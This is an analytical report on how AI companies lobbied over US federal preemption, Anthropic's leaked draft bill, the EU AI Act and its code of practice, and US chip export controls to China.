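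Senators disliked preemption less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Many senators who wanted national rules objected to blocking state laws without replacing them with federal ones. But the moratorium's supporters clearly lacked a majority, even though their party controlled both houses of Congress and the White House.

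The AI companies were divided here as well. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, while Meta, Google and OpenAI supported federal preemption, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had the easier task of defending existing law. State attorneys general and governors from both parties also opposed the moratorium, as did campaigners for children's safety, so the moratorium might well have failed even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

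An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave some areas, such as child safety, to the states. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so these measures amounted to threats of lawsuits and lost funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

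By mid-2026 frontier developers had another reason to want a federal law. The administration had put export controls on Anthropic's models and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest one. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which executives at frontier companies called this case-by-case approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. They now wanted formal rules. A company can prefer strict rules to lenient but unpredictable officials if it cannot tell when the government may stop a product.

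Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require outside evaluators, themselves subject to standards or licensing, to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risks. In return, it would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The moratorium would have banned state regulation without giving safety advocates anything in return.

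The companies' common slogan, "one federal standard", could mean either a ceiling or a floor. A federal ceiling stops states from adding stricter rules, while a floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. A floor therefore protects the public in states with no law but does not give companies uniform rules. Meta argued in 2025 that differing state laws would make compliance harder, a problem that only a ceiling solves. Anthropic says it has accepted since 2024 that Congress may override state safety laws, but only in return for a very strong federal standard. Amodei went further in December 2026, saying that federal law should mainly be a floor.

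Stricter state laws also give companies more reason to want a federal ceiling. When states had few rules, companies gained little from having them overridden and had no reason to accept a demanding federal law in exchange. A company that expects evaluations every four months in Massachusetts might accept yearly federal ones instead. State laws can therefore strengthen the bargaining position of those who want federal rules, unless Congress overrides the states before negotiating those rules.

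### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Such documents rarely become public, and this one let outsiders compare the company's private requests with its public position. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

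*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

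The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might consider it anyway, but if the statute mentions only the harm from blocking the model, the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress meant that harm to count for more.

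The preemption clause in Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights alone. The FRONTIER Act had similar terms, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who was "viscerally angry" about the draft, concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for the evaluators, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules as AI advanced.

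Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. This is a serious weakness, because developers would choose their own evaluators, and the government would need those evaluators' findings to take a developer to court. The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other respects. Hashim praised its security requirements and its provisions on escaped models and on AI that automates AI research.

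David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the same draft as too broad. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The falling cost of computing supports the general worry, but whether a particular start-up would suffer depends on the law's other conditions. A revenue condition like California's would protect a start-up until its revenue passed the threshold.

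Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the safety advocates within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that the draft turned Anthropic's published policy framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. The draft took its definition of a catastrophe from California law. Cimino promised to narrow the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model, but added that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere.

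Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that American workplace-safety law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that frontier AI could cause irreversible damage. Mowshowitz wanted the government to suspend a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. They disagree about which risk is worse. Officials who can act first may suspend a safe model for a few weeks or punish a company they dislike, but waiting for a court may leave a dangerous model in use during the case.

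In the December post that 凤凰网 published, Amodei accepted responsibility for two errors: Anthropic had made the text look like a complete bill, and the text was too broad on preemption. Amodei had not read it and said that a serious attempt to pass a bill would have involved weeks of work with legislators, as SB 1047 had. This makes deliberate deception by Amodei less likely, but it is a weak defence of the company, because the congressional offices that received the text had no reason to think its sender had barely considered it.

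### Is Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

Anthropic's critics mean different things by regulatory capture. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Safety advocates who attacked the leaked bill thought Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. These complaints are compatible, since a law can be too weak for a large developer and too burdensome for a small one, but each needs different evidence to support it.

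The 10^25 threshold and the fixed costs of audits lend some support to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, but the company's record on state laws points the other way. It endorsed SB 53, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue and so do little to keep newcomers out. Anthropic's closest competitors are also large, and Google can pay for evaluations at least as easily as Anthropic can, so Anthropic has little reason to support evaluation requirements as a way of raising Google's costs. Anthropic may still gain from such requirements if it already runs similar evaluations or if business customers pay more for a model that outsiders have checked.

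The evidence for self-protection is stronger. The leaked draft made it difficult to block a model, let developers choose their evaluators and limited what states could do. It came from a company on which the administration had recently imposed export controls. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's judgment that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Avoiding arbitrary treatment is a commercial interest, but it is also a legitimate reason to want judges to review official decisions.

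Amodei says he read public choice theory, the economic study of how self-interest affects politics, while working on SB 1047. He accepts that regulatory capture happens in some industries but thinks critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes almost no sense. His main evidence is that, by his account, Anthropic fought several attempts at preemption and was the first large AI company to support mandatory testing with a power to block releases. He attributes some officials' hostility to Anthropic partly to this campaign. A firm seeking only favourable rules would have had an easier time if it had joined the other companies backing preemption in 2025.

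Amodei argues that court review leads officials to prepare better cases because they must justify their decisions to a judge. He says officials with complete discretion over releases often follow no rigorous procedure and may approve too much. This is plausible, but his post names no agency where it happened. The post also does not explain why the judge should explicitly consider the developer's losses or why the evaluators should need no licence, and a law could require court review without either provision.

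Anthropic's general support for regulation does not show whether it is sincere or self-interested, because either kind of company might support a moderate law. Its positions on particular clauses are better evidence. A company trying to burden start-ups would resist exemptions based on revenue, while one worried about catastrophic risk should accept them for firms whose models are not dangerous. A company protecting itself would also insist on choosing its own evaluators. If Anthropic backed government-selected evaluators, or a short emergency suspension before a court hearing, it would be accepting risks to its own products.

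Amodei has promised to support bills that include mandatory audits, evaluators with employee-level access, and limits on the pace of development. The most revealing test would be a federal bill, backed by the other large companies, that imposed weak duties and barred states from setting stricter ones. Such a bill would save Anthropic money and spare it from stricter state laws. If Anthropic opposed it in private as well as in public, the accusation of regulatory capture would be much weaker, though outsiders might need another leak to learn what the company did in private.

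## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) had a general AI law before any American state regulated frontier developers. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, and its duties take effect in stages. Most of the Act regulates uses of AI, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A separate part regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text.

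### What firms told the Commission

The Commission held a public consultation on how to regulate AI between February and June 2020 and received 1,216 replies. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of them, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. The sample included 201 companies and business associations, 52 of them in technology.

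Respondents rated a series of items from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged six of these ratings into an index of concern about AI, which covered dangers to safety, breaches of rights, discrimination, unexplainable actions, inaccuracy and difficulty in getting compensation. Another six ratings made up an index of regulatory stringency, which measured how important respondents considered compulsory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability.

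Tallberg and colleagues expected businesses to be less concerned than other groups and to want laxer rules. They also expected both gaps to be wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The replies supported all four hypotheses. The table gives the average scores that their statistical model predicted for each group.

| Group | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|
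| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted less regulation than the other groups, but even they rated compulsory requirements as important. Their predicted stringency score fell from 4.4 in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest.

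The differences within business were smaller. Technology firms scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, though the evidence for this gap is weak (p < 0.10). They scored 4.06 on stringency, against 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology firms may want strict rules because these make the market more predictable. But the technology category includes both firms that develop models and firms that build on them, so its average could hide a disagreement between the two.

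The questionnaire could not have revealed that disagreement. Respondents rated the importance of requirements on training data, and a start-up that used someone else's model could answer "very important" hoping that the model's developer would have to meet them. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing a high number. They answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had reason to think about general-purpose models.

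Consultation replies also leave out private lobbying, so the study counted a company that lobbied heavily the same as one that only filled in the form. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its earlier count put the corporate share of such meetings at 86%, and the share for members of the European Parliament at 66%. The group also obtained 134 pages of detailed changes to the Act that Meta had sent to EU governments.

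### The fight over general-purpose models

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that placed binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. About 150 European executives protested in an open letter that the draft law would harm Europe's competitiveness. The letter's initiators included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become the main lobbyist for the model developer Mistral, and René Obermann, the chair of Airbus.

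The governments of France, Germany and Italy then turned against the plan. At a Council working group on 9 November, opposition to any regulation of foundation models was so strong that the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' change of mind to pressure from national AI companies, above all Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

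Later that month, the governments of Italy, France and Germany proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies could report each other's breaches to a new governance body. Governments would consider penalties only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches. The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", which would have put heavier duties on the most powerful models. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises.

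Mistral and Aleph Alpha had unusual access to senior officials for their size. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met a senior Commission official about two months after its founding and dined with President Macron. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, it asked the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves, and the three governments made the same argument. This is good evidence that the governments listened to the firms, but France and Germany also had their own reasons to want European competitors to OpenAI and Google.

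Many firms that build on models wanted the opposite. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which claims to represent 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, had explained why in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. A small firm that uses a large developer's model cannot see the training data, so it cannot document the data or show that the developer managed risks properly. If the law required it to do so, the firm would depend entirely on the developer's good faith.

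Placing duties upstream, on the developer, can also be much cheaper in total. Suppose a check on a model costs €1 million and 500 firms build products on the model. If every firm checked the model separately, the total would be €500 million, mostly for repeated work. If the developer checked it once instead, the firms would only have to check their own products.

Days before the final negotiations, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance published *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, which called for outside assessment of very large models, to be identified by computing power, number of users and number of business customers. But the Alliance welcomed light regulation of models from start-ups and medium-sized firms. It therefore disagreed with the three governments more about how to regulate Google and OpenAI than about how to regulate Mistral.

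Other industry groups took the developers' side. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement with national technology associations, backed the governments' move to require only transparency from developers. It warned that bringing one AI product to market under the Act could cost a firm of 50 employees well over €300,000. The DIGITAL SME Alliance, also worried about small firms' costs, had reached the opposite conclusion. The CCIA and other technology associations rejected a special category for "high impact" models in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023).

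The Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It imposed transparency duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models exceeded a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The three governments had wanted self-regulation and opposed the two tiers, and they lost on both. But the threshold exempted the companies they had been defending from the heavier duties. Corporate Europe Observatory thought that only GPT-4 exceeded it at the time, while the DIGITAL SME Alliance, in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI*, expected it to cover three American companies.

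Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis said it was fine. The DIGITAL SME Alliance was also pleased, because the largest developers now had duties of their own. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the outcome a victory for Big Tech, since negotiators had deleted most of what the Parliament wanted, including checks on fundamental rights. Both accounts are plausible, because the division within industry helped the Parliament keep some binding rules for the largest developers, but those rules were much weaker than its original ones.

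American companies benefited from Mistral's campaign without leading it. People involved in the negotiations told the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that lobbying by Microsoft and Google had faded towards the end. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Free riding would explain these facts without a secret arrangement, though one is possible. Olson expected large firms to pay for campaigns that also benefit small ones, but here the small firm did the campaigning because it could claim to be a European champion and the large American firms could not.

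### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states developers' duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice setting out practical ways to meet them. It published the code on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for those with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every developer that offers models in the EU.

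Meta refused to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice. Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

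Most other large developers signed the whole code. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, without explaining the lower number. Signing did not necessarily mean approval, since Google signed despite its worry that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe.

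Signing the EU code of practice made compliance easier to prove. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials mainly check whether a signatory follows the code, and they promised to treat early shortcomings as good-faith delays. Signatories can withdraw at any time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

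A company that refuses to sign the code must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. xAI has this burden only for transparency and copyright, because the Commission treats each chapter separately. Refusal had few consequences in the first year, since the Commission could not enforce the model rules until August 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, which limits how closely it can examine any company.

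Business models don't explain these choices well. Meta and Mistral both published open-weight models, yet Meta refused to sign the code and Mistral signed it. Mistral may have valued good relations with European governments more, and a small company has fewer lawyers to prepare its own proof of compliance. Meta could afford to prepare that proof. It had also already attacked an earlier draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

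### The campaign for delay

A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) lists Philips, Siemens, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML among them. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* adds Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. The executives said they supported the Act's principles but that the rules were too complex and preparations for them were incomplete.

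Until then, the campaign against the Act had come mainly from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The US government also wanted a delay, and more than 30 European AI start-ups sent their own letter of complaint that week, China Daily reported. Poland had suggested a pause and the Czech Republic had asked for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

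The Commission at first refused, but later in 2025 it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties would have started.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | August 2026 | Unchanged |
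| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products. They got no delay for general-purpose models, although OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* reports that their letter had also asked to postpone the rules for the most powerful ones. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

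Lobbying was not the only reason for the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the official reason, that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk duties began. The new dates fit this explanation quite well, since the high-risk rules lacked standards and were postponed, while the model rules had a finished code of practice and kept their dates. But the dates also fit the lobbying explanation. The high-risk rules affect banks, airlines and manufacturers across Europe, so they had many more powerful opponents, while most large model developers had signed the code and had less reason to keep fighting.

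Companies that disagree about a law's content can still easily agree on delaying it, because a delay saves each of them money for a while and leaves open who should pay in the end. Meta and Mistral are the best example. In the same month, Mistral signed both the code, which offers a way of complying with the rules, and the letter asking for the rules to be delayed. Meta did not sign the code, but Kaplan said that it shared "concerns raised by these businesses".

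The rest of the campaign is weaker evidence for this pattern, because many of its members may never have disagreed with one another. Mistral's lobbyist and Airbus's chair had already worked together on a 2023 letter attacking the content of the draft. The signatories named in the press are mostly large companies, whereas the strongest demands for duties on model developers had come from an association of small firms. Stronger evidence would be a firm that asked for those duties in 2023 and for their postponement in 2025.

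Delay was also harder to win in 2025 than it would have been before the law passed. The status quo now favoured the Act's defenders, because the deadlines would arrive unless the Commission, the Parliament and the Council all agreed to change them. Unity among companies had little visible effect until the Commission changed its mind, and the amendment then took until the last week of July 2026. A later amendment would have helped the companies less, because they would already have had to comply.

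### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand documents from them, test their models and order changes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed since, even though both had signed the full code.

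Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

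The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel through which firms that build on general-purpose models can report suspected breaches by the developers that supply them. These firms see problems that officials may miss, but a firm that relies on a single supplier may hesitate to report it.

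## Chip exports and open-weight models

European firms disagreed about which companies should pay to check AI models. In the United States, two other disputes concern how widely AI should spread. One is over whether chip makers may sell advanced processors to China, and the other is over whether developers may publish the weights of powerful models. Companies that supply computing power earn more when more organisations train and run models, but OpenAI and Anthropic may earn less because some of those organisations compete with them.

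Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a unit of output and spends $4 of that on computing. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no training costs to recover, so it charges $5 and also spends $4 on computing. If customers buy 100 units from the closed developer, $400 goes to computing and $600 is left for research and profit. If they instead buy 250 units from the host, $1,000 goes to computing and the closed developer gets nothing. Computing suppliers gain only because customers buy more when the price falls. If customers still bought 100 units, chip makers might lose, since closed developers spend much of their income on chips for training.

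By this reasoning, Nvidia favours wide diffusion in both disputes, even though it owns part of Anthropic. Cloud providers are harder to classify because they both buy chips and sell computing. Microsoft sided with Anthropic against Nvidia over chip exports in 2025, but with Nvidia over open models in 2026.

### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

The GAIN AI Act was a proposal to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed on 9 October 2025, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. In November, the Republican senator Jim Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four colleagues also introduced it as a separate bill.

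The November text of the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have required a company to get a licence before selling advanced data-centre chips to any firm based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The company would have had to certify that it had publicly announced the planned sale and given American buyers at least 15 business days to request the chips. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, could not reasonably foresee one in the next 12 months, and was not offering foreigners better terms. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse the licence without this certification.

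For example, if a Chinese company agreed to buy 10,000 chips and an American start-up asked for 4,000 of them within three weeks, the start-up would have priority. Nvidia could sell the other 6,000 to China only if it had no backlog. The backlog test would probably have mattered more than the right of first refusal, because it also covered comparable chips made with similar production lines or supplies. Unfilled American orders for Nvidia's best processors could therefore block the sale of a weaker chip designed for China.

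Nvidia would have struggled to pass that test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigned for the bill, reminded senators that Huang had told shareholders in August 2025, "Everything's sold out". The bill provided for this kind of evidence by requiring a seller's forecast to take account of what the seller had told investors.

Warren said small businesses and start-ups would no longer have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. But the bill gave officials no power to choose between American buyers, so Amazon or Microsoft could have bought all the chips offered. Start-ups might still have benefited by renting computing power from them.

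The bill also offered large cloud providers an exemption from export licensing, a more certain benefit than priority. A "trusted United States person" could ship chips to its own data centres in most foreign countries without the usual licences. To qualify, it had to keep most of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership by entities from countries such as China to 10%, pass yearly checks, and keep ownership and control of the chips. The bill had no provision on whether it could rent computing to Chinese customers.

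### Who supported it

Reuters relayed a newspaper report, which it could not verify, that Microsoft had publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. According to the report, Anthropic also supported the bill, while Meta and Google had taken no position. A later Bloomberg story, republished by TTNews as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, also counted Microsoft and Amazon among the bill's supporters. The "major cloud providers" behind the bill were therefore Microsoft and Amazon, not Google.

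Microsoft and Amazon may have cared more about the licence exemption than about priority for chips. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief told investors that the company had been short of space or power rather than processors, and Amazon's chief executive suggested that power was its bottleneck. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes both to argue that chips were not the main constraint. Priority for chips is of little use to a company that lacks the power to run more of them, but easier exports would help it expand in countries with spare electricity. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that both companies and Anthropic favoured the exemption, though Anthropic also stood to gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

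### Nvidia's victory in 2025

Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily serve Americans first and then sell to China. This is a good answer to the claim that there was no shortage, but the procedure could have been costly even if chips were plentiful. Brookings points out that a Chinese buyer would know an American could take the chips at the last minute. The buyer might offer less or turn to a supplier outside the United States. Officials might also judge with hindsight that Nvidia should have foreseen a backlog that a factory problem had caused.

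These costs would have fallen mainly on sales to China, which many of the bill's supporters wanted to discourage anyway. More fundamentally, supporters expected Chinese AI developers to fall behind without American chips, while Brookings expected Chinese chip makers to take over the market and improve.

Nvidia increased its federal lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The article puts Nvidia's sales lost to export controls at an estimated $50 billion. If half of that was profit, a $4.9 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of regaining the sales by just 0.02 percentage points. Nvidia therefore had a strong financial incentive to pay for a campaign alone, even though rival chip makers such as AMD could also benefit.

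White House support for Nvidia, and not just money, helps explain the result. Amazon spent $17.9 million on all its lobbying that year and Microsoft spent $9.4 million, together more than five times Nvidia's total. In September David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the provision. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) explains that the administration thought the provision would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China and with a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that by November White House officials were lobbying Congress against it.

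On 3 December 2025 Huang visited the Capitol and discussed exports with Trump, according to Oninvest's *U.S. Congress won't crack down harder on Nvidia chip sales to China*. The same day, news emerged that negotiators had left the provision out of the defence bill, and the text that the House and Senate then agreed did not contain it.

The administration had opposed the provision since September for its own reasons, so Huang's visit may have been less decisive than its timing suggests. The House had never included the provision in its version of the defence bill, so opponents only had to stop the negotiators from accepting the Senate's version. Nvidia's lobbying may have strengthened the administration's resolve, but the public record cannot show by how much.

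### Chip sales and the bills of 2026

The administration had already allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip, in July 2025. In December it moved to license the H200, which was better than anything Chinese firms made, but Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained off limits. Seven months later, officials were still approving H200 buyers selectively. Forkast cites a Reuters report that they had cleared a ZTE telecoms company and the server maker Maginfra.

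The H200 decision led Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to introduce the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December. The bill would give Congress 30 days to block a chip sale to an adversary, much as it can review arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the first draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20. In January Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 to approve a version that would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years.

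Anthropic supported this campaign openly. In February Dario Amodei met Warren on the day she announced that she and Banks planned another bill, which would ban certain chip sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). By July senators had added the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks' office. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

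The technology industry opposed all three measures, though different companies objected to different ones. Around the start of September, the trade association ITI asked Congress to remove them from the defence bill, and Anthropic decided to leave the association in protest, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic evidently could not veto ITI's position. ITI lost Anthropic's dues, but its remaining members could then maintain their opposition more easily. Later that month, Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

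### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips abroad that it is not allowed to import. If a data centre in Malaysia owns the chips, the developer can send its data and programs over the internet and download the trained model. Controls on physical shipments do not prevent this, because the chips never enter China.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule threatens foreign cloud companies that serve these firms. It also threatens Nvidia, which had earned money from Chinese demand through the cloud companies' orders without selling chips to China. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit if the rule leaves their Chinese competitors with less computing power. The Business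 Times cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely lost access to such data centres.

Members of Congress also wanted to restrict remote access by law. An administration can withdraw its own rule but cannot repeal a statute, so the AI Overwatch Act would limit the president's freedom to trade away chip access in talks with China.

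### Huang before Congress

By then, investigators were examining whether intermediaries had diverted chips to China, and lawmakers were asking about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. According to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, Huang resigned on 12 November but soon returned as chief executive after Trump vouched for him.

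House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he admitted smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

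Despite this access, Huang faced criticism from senators of both parties. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, complained of smuggling and of Chinese developers renting American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Warren said that Huang had put profits ahead of national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes their opening statements.

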